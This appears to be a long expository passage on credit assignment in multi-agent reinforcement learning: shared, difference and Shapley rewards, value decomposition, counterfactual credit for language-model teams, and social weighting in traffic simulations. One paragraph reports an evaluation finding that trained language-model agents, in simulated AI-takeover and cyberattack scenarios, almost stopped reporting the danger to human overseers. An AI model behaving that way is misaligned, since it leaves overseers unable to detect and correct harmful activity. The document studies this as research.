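Developers of language-model teams have mostly been cautious about shared rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys a non-exhaustive selection of 84 papers and systems. Of the 51 with a classifiable reward, 10 used a shared reward and 15 a hybrid of several kinds. Zhang also warns that uniform credit becomes diluted as the record of a team's work gets longer. According to Zarov and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct up to a hundred sub-agents, trained only the agent in charge and froze the sub-agents' weights, because credit was too ambiguous and training too unstable.

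### Avalon-M1: nine agents and one reward

Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, trained every agent in an organisation of language models on one collective reward, without trying to estimate each agent's contribution. Kimi's developers had avoided this approach. The model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists, all with the same weights. The agents differ only in their instructions and in what they have read so far. They share files and a message board, and each can read everything the others have written.

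Training works as follows.

1. Up to nine agents work on a task until they finish or reach a deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five in the course of training.
2. The software adds up the rewards that all the agents have earned. There are small penalties for faulty tool calls and for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allows.
3. Sixteen organisations attempt the same task, and the algorithm compares each one's total with the group's.
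4. If an organisation did better than its group, every word that any of its agents wrote becomes more likely in future. If it did worse, every word becomes less likely.

A specialist that wasted five hours in a winning organisation therefore gets the same reward as the one that solved the problem. The designers compensated by using many runs, about 14,000 per update towards the end of training. Because all agents share one set of weights, every agent in every run contributed to the same policy.

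The organisations improved. Averaged over 16 benchmarks outside the training tasks and over all team sizes, including single agents, scores rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after 200 updates. In the trained model, a chief executive with eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of the 16, by 3.6 points on average over all of them. The benefit was largest where the work could be divided or checked:

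| Benchmark | One agent | Up to eight specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% |
| Financial analysis (FrontierFinance) | 38.1% | 42.5% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 41.6% |

Much of this benefit came from doing more work rather than from cooperating. An organisation usually writes several times as much text as a single agent. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had written as much as the organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the gain on the benchmarks where the organisation had been ahead. Eight agents that worked separately, with a final step to pick the best answer, came within a point of the organisation's average.

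The organisation's main advantage was speed. Excluding delays from busy servers, it was calculated to need 48 minutes for an olympiad problem, compared with 132 for the long-working single agent. The deadlines had given agents a reason to learn to work in parallel, which earned more before time ran out.

The agents also cooperated more. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%, and the share in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. One would hope to see this under a collective reward, which rewards an agent as much for a teammate's progress as for its own.

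Avalon-M1 shows that a team of nine agents can learn useful teamwork from a single score. Zarov and colleagues did not train a version that estimated each agent's contribution, so it is unknown whether doing so would have helped. They also lacked the computing budget to train a comparison model only as a single agent, and they say it is unclear whether the method alone would work for hundreds of agents.

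### Cooperation in games with private payoffs

All agents in an Avalon organisation shared one reward during training, so no agent could gain by harming the organisation. Zarov and colleagues then tested ten versions of the model, saved between update 50 and update 200, in situations where each agent had something of its own to lose. They ran each oversight and self-sacrifice scenario 30 times per version.

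The public goods game gives every player an endowment to keep or contribute to a common pot. Without punishment, average contributions rose from 49% of the endowment at update 50 to 81% at update 100, then fell to 31% at update 150 and ended at 51%. Every version of the model gave generously at first, but in later versions contributions tended to fall as the game went on. In 71% of the runs from update 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

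In the stag hunt, each of eight players chooses between a stag and a hare. A hare guarantees 4 tokens, while a stag is worth more but only if at least six players choose it. Over training, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. The agents' written reasoning focused more on the safety of the hare and the risk that others would not join in, but it did not become more selfish in tone. Similarly, the robots in the earlier example leave the table alone because their partners might not lift.

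A third game had eight players in two teams, who could spend tokens for themselves, for their team, for everybody or against the other team. Spending against the other team fell from 56% to around 2%, then rose to between 10% and 12%. The players spent most of the freed tokens on themselves. The pool that benefited all eight never received more than 1%.

Over training, contributions without punishment ended about where they had started, and the share of players choosing the stag fell by more than two fifths. This suggests that the team reward did not teach a general willingness to accept losses. Zarov and colleagues conclude that the model's cooperation became more conditional, lasting where rules enforce it or where it brings a benefit within the game, and weakening where it depends on trust. The training reward may explain this. An agent that spent time on a teammate's problem lost no reward,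 so training could strengthen the habit of helping without making the agent more willing to help at a loss to itself.

The self-sacrifice scenario comes closest to testing whether an agent will accept a serious loss. Eight crew members are trapped with a limited supply of breathing gas, and two must leave, and almost certainly die, for the other six to survive. The crew can draw lots, but nobody has to obey the result. In all 270 runs up to update 190, enough agents left in time. Departures beyond the two needed fell from 0.73 per run at update 50 to 0.20 at update 200. Agents chosen by lot obeyed 61% of the time at update 50 and 77% at update 170.

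At update 200, obedience was back to 68%, and the arrangement failed in 2 of the 30 runs. The crew drew lots, but most of those drawn declined to go and nobody volunteered in their place. One of them, Dale, wrote on the first day, "Happy to go if the group thinks I should", and suggested that the crew settle on two names. The group and the agents it had drawn each left the decision to the other. On the seventh day the gas ran out with six or seven still aboard, including Dale. Two failures in 30 runs are too few to show a trend, but they show that an agent can agree to a sacrifice in principle and still not make it.

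Loyalty to the team may also harm people outside it. In simulations of an AI takeover and of a cyberattack, the agents kept refusing to take part, but as training went on they almost stopped reporting the danger to human overseers. In a third scenario, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because training never rewarded agents for reporting to outsiders, but they stress that their experiments do not isolate this cause.

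The same caution applies to the games. They follow one model through one training run, starting at update 50, so we cannot tell how cooperative the model was before it learned from the collective reward. There is also no comparison model, so we cannot tell whether the collective reward or some other part of training caused the changes. Still, the games give good reason not to assume that behavior learned from a collective reward carries over to other situations. Cars that have learned from total travel time to take the long road may keep taking it on the roads where they learned, but behave quite differently in a queue for a charging station, where each could lose its own place.

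## Working out what each agent contributed

Most of the variation in an agent's team reward comes from what the other agents do. A designer can remove much of that noise by subtracting the part of the reward that the agent could not have influenced.

### The difference reward

Let G be the system's score. The difference reward for agent i is

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

When agent i changes its action and the other agents keep theirs, the second term stays the same because it does not include agent i. The agent's difference reward D therefore changes by exactly as much as the system's score G. The other agents' actions affect both terms, and much of their effect cancels in the subtraction.

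In the two-road example, the score is minus the total travel time, so a car's difference reward is minus the marginal cost of its trip (its own time plus the delay to others). At the system optimum, with 70 cars on the short road and 50 on the long one, the figures are:

| Car | Minutes added if it stays | Minutes added if it switches |
|---|---|---|
| On the short road | 35 + 34.5 = 69.5 | 70 |
| On the long road | 70 | 35.5 + 35 = 70.5 |

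The optimum is the only stable split, meaning the only one where no car can improve its difference reward by switching roads. When n cars share the short road, each adds n − ½ minutes to the total. With 71 or more cars on the short road, a car there does better by leaving, and with 69 or fewer, a car on the long road does better by joining them.

The cars can also learn this quickly. While all 120 choose by coin toss, the average rewards for the two roads differ by 10 minutes, as they did with the team reward. But the standard deviation of the difference reward is only 5.5 minutes on short-road mornings, instead of 59, and zero on long-road mornings. A car needs about three mornings to notice the gap, instead of 550, which is nearly as fast as learning from its own travel time.

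At the optimum, the difference reward is −70 for the long-road cars and −69.5 for the short-road cars, although the short-road cars arrive in half the time. The rewards are close because the difference reward measures a trip's effect on the total, not how the passenger fares. It also gives a minute of delay to others the same weight as a minute of the car's own, whereas some designers of car routing give delay to others less weight.

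### Alignment and learnability

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) sets out two requirements for an individual reward that serves the whole system.

An agent's reward can be judged on alignment and learnability. A reward is aligned, or "factored", if a change in that agent's behaviour alone raises the reward exactly when it raises the system's score. Learnability is the ratio of how strongly the reward responds to the agent's own actions to how strongly it responds to everyone else's. A car's own travel time is easy to learn from but not aligned, and the team reward has the opposite problem.

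The difference reward is aligned and usually much easier to learn from, though some noise remains. In the two-road example, the delay a car causes depends on how many others are on the road, so the reward has to vary with their choices. Tumer and Wolpert note in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that a system cannot in general combine alignment with perfect learnability for every agent.

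When individual rewards add up to the system's score, any change that makes every agent better off also raises the score. But a single agent can still gain while the others lose more, which lowers the score. Wolpert and colleagues tested what happens in that case.

In their experiment, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors scored y × e^(−y/6), which is highest with six visitors and falls towards zero as more come. The experimenters compared three training rewards: the whole week's score (the team reward), an equal share of the score for the night the agent chose, and the difference reward. The equal shares added up to the week's score, yet agents trained on them did badly and got worse over time. The team reward and the difference reward both reached the optimum, but the team reward took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference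 reward. In a version where only one night counted, the team reward took five times as long as the difference reward.

There are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold in a week, so the best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh, a bad outcome for most of them. In a typical run, agents with the difference reward had settled into exactly this pattern by week 2,000, with a score of 13.05. By then, agents with the team reward had reached 6.01, and those with equal shares had reached 3.25.

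The difference reward gives the 132 agents no incentive to move. If one of them moved to a night with six visitors, its equal share would rise from almost nothing to 0.31, but the bar's total and the agent's difference reward would both fall by 0.03. If an agent's own result is its share of the night's score, each of the 132 gives up nearly all of the share it could get by moving, for the sake of the optimum.

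### Choosing the default action

A designer doesn't have to remove the agent from the calculation. The second term can instead use a default action, such as taking the long road, or an average over the agent's possible actions. Tumer and Wolpert show that any of these keeps the reward aligned, provided the term does not depend on what the agent actually did. At the optimum of the two-road example, three such choices give the following rewards:

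| What the second term assumes | Short-road car: stays / switches | Long-road car: stays / switches |
|---|---|---|
| The car makes no trip | −69.5 / −70 | −70 / −70.5 |
| The car takes the long road | +0.5 / 0 | 0 / −0.5 |
| The average of the two roads | +0.25 / −0.25 | +0.25 / −0.25 |

In every row, switching lowers a car's reward by half a minute, so the incentive is the same. The apparent size of the car's contribution, however, depends on the default. A long-road car may appear to make the total 70 minutes worse, contribute nothing, or improve the total by a quarter of a minute. Difference rewards are therefore good for comparing one agent's possible actions, but their size has no meaning without a stated default.

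The default also affects how fast agents learn. Tumer and Wolpert show that, under mild approximations, subtracting an average over the agent's own actions makes its reward easiest to learn from. They tested this on a problem with 100 faulty measuring devices. Each device had an agent that decided whether to include it, and the goal was to minimize the average error. Agents trained on the system's score struggled, while those trained with the average subtracted did best. With 1,000 devices, the latter beat a simple search algorithm by a factor of about twenty. The average over an agent's actions can be hard to calculate, and *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* uses a fixed default for simplicity.

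COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, applies the same idea when nobody has a formula for the score. During training, a neural network called a critic learns to predict the team's return from the situation and everyone's actions. For each agent, the algorithm takes the critic's prediction for the actions actually taken and subtracts the average prediction over all the actions that agent could have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each one. It keeps the other agents' actions fixed when computing this average.

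When the two robots clear a room, lifting the table together scores 10 and a mismatched attempt scores −5. If the partner lifts and the robot chooses each of its three actions a third of the time, the average score is (10 − 5 − 5)/3 = 0. Measured against this average, lifting gets a credit of 10, and carrying chairs or sweeping gets −5. The credits are accurate only if the critic's predictions are, and the method needs a list of possible actions to average over.

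### Shapley values

The difference reward can look odd when agents work on the same job. Suppose two robots are working on a job worth 10. If either could do it alone, removing one changes nothing, so both get a difference reward of 0. If the job needs both, each gets 10, although the team earned only 10 in total.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the score so that the agents' shares always add up to the total. If the agents join the team one at a time, the score rises by some amount when each arrives. An agent's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders of arrival. In both robot examples it is 5, because each robot adds 10 in half the orders and nothing in the other half.

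The calculation requires the score of every possible subset of agents. There are 1,024 subsets for ten agents and more than 10³⁶ for 120, so in practice designers have to sample or approximate.

Shapley values also need not be aligned, so a rule that divides a score fairly after the event can be a poor training reward. In the two-road example, the 70 cars on the short road are interchangeable and spend 2,450 minutes in total, so each one's Shapley share is 35 minutes, the same as its own travel time. A long-road car's share is 70 minutes. If it switched roads, its share would fall to 35.5 minutes, but the total travel time across both roads would rise. Cars trained on these shares would end up at the selfish equilibrium. The equal shares that failed in the bar experiment are also Shapley values, since all visitors on the same night are interchangeable.

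### When the difference reward is not enough

The designer has to know what the score would have been without the agent. For the roads and the bar, a formula gives the answer, and an agent needs to know only how many others made the same choice. Where there is no formula, the designer can rerun the simulation without the agent. For 120 cars, this takes 121 simulations for every morning of training.

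Wolpert and colleagues avoid the extra runs by replacing the agent's actions with the default in the recorded history and recalculating the score, even if the edited history could never have happened. The agent's reward stays aligned with the system's goal only if they also reset everything the agent's actions influenced. Suppose one robot parks in a corridor and another takes a three-minute detour to get past. If the edited history removes the parked robot but keeps the detour, the three minutes appear in both the actual and recalculated scores and cancel, so the parked robot never learns that it was in the way.

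Even when the counterfactual is exact, the difference reward's lower noise helps agents reach an equilibrium sooner, but that equilibrium may not be the best one. D and G change by the same amount whenever one agent acts differently, so they have the same equilibria, including the bad ones. With D, for example, the two robots would still learn to leave the table alone. Tumer and Wolpert acknowledge the problem in geometric terms, noting that a stable point is a maximum along each agent's own axis, but there may be a higher point in a direction that requires several agents to move at once.

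### Splitting the team's value into parts

Value decomposition works from the team reward without any counterfactual runs. For each agent, the algorithm learns a value for every action the agent could take in its current situation. It adjusts these values so that, combined, they predict the team's return as well as possible. Training can use information about the whole team, but afterwards each agent takes whichever of its own actions has the highest value.

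Letting each agent choose actions by its own values works only if the agents' individual best actions together form the team's best joint action. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calls this condition Individual-Global-Max. VDN, the value-decomposition network of Sunehag and colleagues, meets it by adding the agents' values to get the team's value. QMIX allows more complicated combinations, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the team's.

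The extra freedom can change which actions the agents choose. *QMIX* (2018) describes a game in which the first agent's opening move decides which of two further games the pair will play. One always gives a reward of 7. The other gives 8 if both agents choose their second action, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. When the agents explore at random, VDN's best-fitting sum is 6.5 for the pair of actions worth 8, so VDN chooses the game that always gives 7. QMIX learned the correct values and got 8.

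Both methods failed on another small game, which Son and colleagues used to test them. Two agents each have three actions, and the team receives these payoffs:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is for both to play A. If the partner plays each action equally often, A averages (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.3, while B and C average (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. The closest additive fit gives the following estimates:

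| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −6.2 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| **B** | −4.9 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| **C** | −4.9 | −3.6 | −3.6 |

The best pair has the lowest estimate, so both agents choose B or C and get 0. QMIX can't represent this game either, because it requires an agent's actions to keep the same ranking whatever the partner does. Here, A is the best reply to A and the worst reply to B or C.

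The condition can be met here, since values of 1 for A and 0 for the other actions would lead both agents to the best pair. But VDN trains the agents' values to add up to the payoffs, and these values don't.

The result also depends on how the partner behaves during training. As with the robots and the table, A becomes the better choice on average once the partner plays it often enough. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) prove a more general version in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*. They show that when agents learn from data that their current policies produce, additive values can settle near the optimum if they start close enough to it, but that the values may never settle when agents learn from other data.

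Later methods relax the additive form. QTRAN learns the team's value separately and trains the individual values to pick out the same best joint action. This solved the three-action game. Son and colleagues present QTRAN as more general than both VDN and QMIX. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) agrees that it is more general than VDN but finds its relationship to QMIX unclear, and reports that more recent methods often outperform it. One of these, QPLEX, can represent every case that meets the condition, though Wang and colleagues warn that it may not scale as well. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the broader criticism that the performance of such methods depends heavily on the form of combination the designer picks.

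### Why an agent's value is not its contribution

It is tempting to treat the individual values that VDN learns as a record of who contributed what. Wang and colleagues derived a formula that shows why this is a mistake. With two agents that explore independently, the value of an agent's action is the sum of three terms:

1. the average payoff of that action over whatever the partner did in the training data
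2. minus half the overall average payoff
3. plus a constant for each agent, where the two constants add up to zero

The first two terms are much like a counterfactual comparison, since they measure an action against a baseline that doesn't depend on it. In the three-action game, they give −5.3 + 2.2 = −3.1 for A, and −4 + 2.2 = −1.8 for B and C.

The third term is arbitrary. Suppose training adds 100 to each of one agent's values and subtracts 100 from each of the other's. The first agent now has values of 96.9, 98.2 and 98.2, and the second has −103.1, −101.8 and −101.8. Every pair of actions has the same total as before, and both agents make the same choices. The first agent has not contributed more, and its principal is no better off. In a warehouse, a low value for the robot that holds the door open may therefore reflect only the network's initial weights.

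### Credit in teams of language models

Avalon-M1 learned teamwork without individual credit, but other developers have tried to work out what each language model contributed. This is still a small field. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed credit-assignment methods for language models up to the end of July 2026 and classified only 4 of 56 core methods as multi-agent.

Three methods from 2026 adapt the counterfactual idea to text. Li, Tian and colleagues introduced CCPO in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Chen, Sun and colleagues introduced C3 in *The Trace Is the State*, and *Who Deserves the Reward?* introduced SHARP. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and MuSiQue contains questions that need several facts in sequence.

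| Method | Change to the run | Score, compared with a shared reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | Remove the first agent's message | MATH500: 1.0 to 2.2 points higher | Extra answers to generate and grade |
| C3 | Replace one message and rerun the later agents | MATH500: 82.8% against 74.5% | 120 million training tokens against 214 million, in a test with longer answers |
| SHARP | Mask one worker's output at a time | MuSiQue: 50.8% against 47.0% | 1,345 seconds per training batch against 684 |

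#### Removing an agent

CCPO trains two models, a Thinker that writes reasoning and a Solver that reads it and gives the final answer. The Solver also answers the same question alone, without the Thinker's message. The Thinker gets positive credit if only the joint answer is right, negative credit if only the solo answer is right, and no credit if both are right or both are wrong. The method can't treat the Solver the same way, because without a Solver there is no answer to grade, so the Solver learns from a mixture of the joint and solo results.

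Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result does not bias the direction of learning, provided the solo result does not depend on what the Thinker wrote. Any benefit there must come from lower noise, as with the difference reward. They also show that noise falls only if the solo result is a good enough baseline. The gains are modest, perhaps because the optimiser they used with the shared reward already compares each answer with others to the same question.

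Outside MATH500, the results were mixed. On a small set of competition problems, CCPO raised one model's score from 20% to 35% and lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. Each figure comes from a single training run. With a different optimiser, one model also scored 2.6 points lower on MATH500 with CCPO than with the shared reward. The evidence supports a small benefit for some pairs of models, but not a general advantage.

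#### Replacing a message

Removing a message also gives later agents input that differs from what they are used to reading. Chen and colleagues prove that this can shift the credit for every message an agent might have written at that point by the same amount, and that collecting more runs does not reduce the shift. The shift leaves the ranking of one agent's messages intact but makes comparisons between agents unreliable. In the cases where the message mattered most, it averaged 0.20 on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1.

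C3 replaces the message instead:

1. The team works on a problem while the software records everything that each agent reads and writes.
2. At one agent's turn, the same agent writes several alternative messages from the same starting point.
3. The later agents finish the task from each alternative, in some cases several times.
4. A message's credit is its average final score minus the average for the other alternatives.

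Suppose an agent writes two plans and a second agent attempts four solutions from each. If three attempts succeed with the first plan and one with the second, the plans get credits of +0.5 and −0.5. This takes ten messages, while running both agents eight separate times would take sixteen. C3 can run every counterfactual and still use fewer training tokens than its competitors because it reuses the shared beginning.

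The 8-point gain on MATH500 held over five training runs, but with a limit of 512 tokens per message. With a limit of 2,048, the model scored 88.5% before training and 89.5% after training with C3. Much of the 8-point gain may therefore come from learning to finish within the shorter limit. A model trained with a team reward at the 2,048-token limit reached 89.0% before training broke down and its score fell to 1.9%. Each method was run only once at this limit, so this may not be typical.

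Chen and colleagues also compared these reruns with a critic that predicts the value of each message, as COMA does. As a reference, they ranked alternative messages by rerunning each one 16 times. Rankings from four reruns per message had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. The critic, trained on the same kind of data, reached only 0.29.

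Reruns gave a less reliable ranking in longer chains. When Chen and colleagues split the reruns of the opening message into two halves, agreement between the halves was 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten. Most of the decline occurred because the first of the ten agents only restated the problem, so its alternative messages differed little in value. The designer also has to sample 40 messages per problem in the longer chain, instead of 8, to give each agent as many alternatives as in the shorter one.

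The method is exact only if the record includes everything that affects what happens next. Records of agents that only read and write text meet this condition, but records of an assistant that has booked a seat on a real website do not. Zhang constructs an example in which an unrecorded factor determines both what the agent does and what would have happened if it had acted differently. The agent's action helps on average in one version of the example and harms on average in the other, yet both versions produce the same records.

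#### Masking workers one at a time

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, trains a planner that delegates parts of a question to workers. The paper starts from the Shapley formula, but SHARP masks each worker only once and compares the final grade with and without that worker's output. The resulting credit is a difference reward with an empty message as the default. Each worker's training reward gives equal weight to this credit and the team's grade, and adds a small bonus for valid tool use.

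The planner can't be masked, so its credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. This part of the reward is not clearly aligned with the system-wide goal. A planner that could answer a question alone gets no such credit for doing so, but it gets some if it delegates a step that the answer then depends on. The planner's reward also includes the team's grade, which limits the incentive to delegate unnecessarily.

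Training took about twice as long, but the trained team used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100. The share of worker calls that turned a right answer into a wrong one fell from 5.5% to 4.4%, and the share that corrected a wrong one rose from 11% to 13%. The remaining calls, more than four in five, did not change the grade. The MuSiQue test set had 200 questions, so the improvement there amounts to seven or eight more correct answers. On one of the other three benchmarks, the gain over the shared reward was only 0.2 points.

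One of the paper's examples of a harmful worker shows how much such credit depends on the grading. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties did not yet exist. With the worker's message masked, the planner reasoned that Jefferson's views were closest to those of the later Democratic-Republican Party. The grading favoured the run without the worker, so in training the worker would have received negative credit for an accurate answer.

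## Weighing an agent's own reward against the effect on others

A designer who thinks the difference reward asks too much of one passenger can give delay to others a smaller weight:

training reward = own result + β × effect on others

Here β is the social weight. For a car, its own result is minus its travel time, and its effect on others is minus the total delay its trip causes them. With β = 0 the car learns from its own travel time alone, and with β = 1 the formula is the difference reward.

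### What the weight does on two roads

With n cars on the short road, a car there does better by leaving if its own time plus β times the delay it causes is more than 70 minutes:

n/2 + β × (n − 1)/2 > 70

With all 120 cars on the short road, the left side is 60 + 59.5β. Nobody leaves until β passes 10/59.5, or about 0.17, so a designer who chose β = 0.1 would get exactly the selfish equilibrium. Larger weights do change the routes:

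| β | Cars on the short road | Cars on the long road | Time on the short road | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.16 | 120 | 0 | 60 minutes | 7,200 minutes |
| 0.2 | 116 | 4 | 58 minutes | 7,008 minutes |
| 0.5 | 93 | 27 | 46.5 minutes | 6,214.5 minutes |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 35 minutes | 5,950 minutes |
| 2 | 47 | 73 | 23.5 minutes | 6,214.5 minutes |

At β = 0.5, the group gets 79% of the possible saving, and only 27 drivers take the long road instead of 50. Each of the 27 still loses 10 minutes compared with the selfish equilibrium, because the long road takes 70 minutes however many use it. In this example, a lower weight therefore reduces the number of drivers who lose time, but not how much each one loses. A weight above 1 also wastes time, because it sends too many drivers onto the long road. At β = 2, the total travel time is the same as at β = 0.5.

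An agent that maximises this reward gives up a minute only if others gain at least 1/β minutes. At β = 0.5, a car on the long road could save 23 minutes by switching, but it stays because switching would delay the others by a total of 46.5 minutes.

### Automated cars among human drivers

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first tested a social weight in a case where no driver has to sacrifice anything for the group. In their simulation, 22 drivers choose between a short route, on which they must give way at a junction, and a slightly longer one with priority. Each driver and the group as a whole do best if everyone takes the short route. The simulated human drivers settled on it within 200 days. Ten of them then switched to automated cars, which had to learn to choose a route themselves.

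Selfish automated cars did poorly at learning the best combination of routes. Their trips averaged 62 to 66 seconds, depending on the algorithm, and the human drivers' trips averaged 64 to 70. With a social term in the reward for the cars' effect on others, the averages fell to 57 to 59 seconds for the automated cars and 51 to 52 for the human drivers. Psarou and colleagues also checked all 1,024 combinations of routes for the ten cars and found the same single equilibrium at every weight they tried on the social term, from 0 to 100. The social term therefore made the best outcome easier to learn without changing it.

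They suggest that their proof of this extends easily to bigger networks. But in the proof they assume that the quicker route for the car is also better for the other cars. That is false on the two roads, where raising β from 0 to 1 lowers the equilibrium number of cars on the short road from 120 to 70.

Most of these experiments used a weight of 200, which isn't on the same scale as the β in the table above. Psarou and colleagues passed each delay to another car through a function that never exceeds 1, then added up the results. A delay of 3 seconds therefore counts almost as much as a delay of 30, so the social term is closer to a count of the cars held up than to a sum of their lost time.

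Another short test used the road network of Saint-Arnoult, where the equilibrium and the optimum differ. It had 111 drivers, ten of them in automated cars, and β was 0.3. The total travel time of 27,494 seconds fell by 5 seconds, which is well within the variation between repeated runs. Six of the ten automated cars became faster and four became slower, by one to two seconds each. Together the ten saved 7 seconds, nearly all of which came from a single car.

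In October 2026, Psarou and colleagues reported the much larger Ingolstadt experiment mentioned earlier, which they repeated with 523 vehicles in the French town of Provins. It ran as follows:

1. For 300 simulated days, human drivers choose among four routes each and adjust to the travel times they experience.
2. On day 301, some of them switch to automated cars. The remaining human drivers stop learning and keep choosing routes with the same probabilities.
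3. The automated cars train for 10,000 days, each learning separately. To find out how much a car delayed the others, the software reruns the day without it.
4. The cars stop learning, and the experimenters measure travel times over 100 further days.

The table below shows how trips in Ingolstadt changed with 40% of vehicles automated, compared with before the automated cars arrived. The β = 0.2 row is approximate because it comes from rounded differences.

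| β | Human drivers | Automated cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66% longer | 3.74% shorter | 0.50% shorter |
| 0.1 | 1.06% longer | 3.79% shorter | 0.88% shorter |
| 0.2 | about 1.0% longer | about 2.5% shorter | about 0.4% shorter |

At β = 0.5, human drivers did even better, but the automated cars did worse, as did vehicles on average. The same pattern appeared in Provins at higher weights. A β of 0.1 helped human drivers and automated cars and improved the overall average, 0.5 helped human drivers but hurt the automated cars, and 1 also made the average worse.

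The best-supported result is that a small weight removed about a third of the harm to human drivers. Psarou and colleagues also say that the automated cars gained consistently across cities and repetitions. But in Ingolstadt the gain was 0.05 percentage points, while results varied by about 0.7 points between repetitions, so it is safer to say that the automated cars lost nothing on average.

The automated cars lost nothing, plausibly because the social term counts delays to every other vehicle, including other automated ones. Several hundred cars that each look for their own quickest route can crowd onto the same streets, and giving a little weight to others' delays spreads them out. As β rose, the routes did shift this way, with fewer automated cars choosing the second of their four options and more choosing the other three.

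The experiment doesn't show why the benefit ran out so early. On the two roads the total keeps falling until β reaches 1, but in Ingolstadt the average was already worse at 0.2 than at 0.1. Noise is a plausible cause, because the social term adds up small changes in the travel times of 1,034 other vehicles. Removing one car from a detailed simulation can change which vehicle gets through a gap in traffic at a junction across town. As β grows, these chance effects make up more of the reward, which was also a problem with team rewards.

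The way results are measured may also contribute. The cars learn from times in seconds, but the results are averages of each vehicle's percentage change. A policy that saves a minute on a long trip and adds half a minute to a short one lowers the total time but can still make the average percentage worse.

### When only some cars get the social reward

Rerunning every day once for each of 414 automated cars took about 4.1 million extra simulations. To run fewer, Psarou and colleagues gave the social reward, with β = 0.1, to only part of the automated fleet. They tried the most influential 40% and 50% of the cars, in addition to the most influential tenth and the random tenth described earlier. They ranked the cars by how much each car's choice of route changed total travel time in 800,000 sampled days.

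| Cars with the social reward | Their own trips | Selfish automated cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential 50% | 3.51% shorter | 4.05% shorter | 1.17% longer |
| Most influential 40% | 3.30% shorter | 4.10% shorter | 1.25% longer |
| Most influential 10% | 0.18% longer | 4.21% shorter | 1.50% longer |
| Random 10% | 3.45% shorter | 3.78% shorter | 1.60% longer |

The third row looks like a clear case of sacrifice, with about 41 cars giving up the benefit that all the others get. The gap between them and the selfish cars is 4.39 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for the random tenth.

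The random tenth is an imperfect comparison because an influential car delays others more, so the social term affects it more strongly and it may really have more to give up. A better comparison would be how those same 41 cars did when they were selfish. The paper doesn't report that, but its other figures give some idea. The most influential 40% include the most influential 10%. If that top tenth did equally badly in both runs, the other cars with the social reward must have had trips about 4.5% shorter, which is better than the selfish cars did. So the social reward doesn't seem to put a car at a disadvantage in general.

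The averages also support this. Automated cars' trips were 3.74% shorter on average when all of them were selfish and 3.78% shorter when the top tenth was social. If the top tenth had originally done as well as the rest and lost nearly 4 points because of the new reward, the other automated cars would have had to gain almost half a point each, about three times what the human drivers gained. It seems more likely that many of the 41 were badly placed from the start, perhaps because all four of their routes pass through the same congested streets. Some of the gap may still be a real sacrifice, but 4.39 points is probably a large overestimate.

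### How much weight is enough

The β that a system needs depends on what an agent gives up compared with what the others gain. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) built a measure on this. In their scheme, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent i receives

s × Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards)

The *self-interest level* of a game is the largest weight s that agents can put on their own reward while each still does best by cooperating, whatever the others do. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player can take 1 for itself by defecting or give the other player 3 by cooperating. The other player's reward has weight 1 − s, so cooperating is better if 3 × (1 − s) is more than s, and the self-interest level is 3/4.

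The corresponding social weight is the weight on another agent's reward divided by the weight on one's own, or

β = (1 − s) / ((n − 1) × s)

For the prisoner's dilemma this gives 1/3, because cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. The lowest self-interest level is 1/n, where each agent receives an equal share of the total reward (a team reward) and β is 1.

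A game played over thousands of steps doesn't fit in a payoff table, so Willis and colleagues later estimated the level by training agents. They first trained the agents on only their own rewards, adding players one at a time, to make them thoroughly selfish. Then they lowered s in steps to find the largest s at which the group's total reward was not measurably worse than the best they had seen.

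| Game | Self-interest level | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest: the apple-picking game described earlier, with seven agents | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
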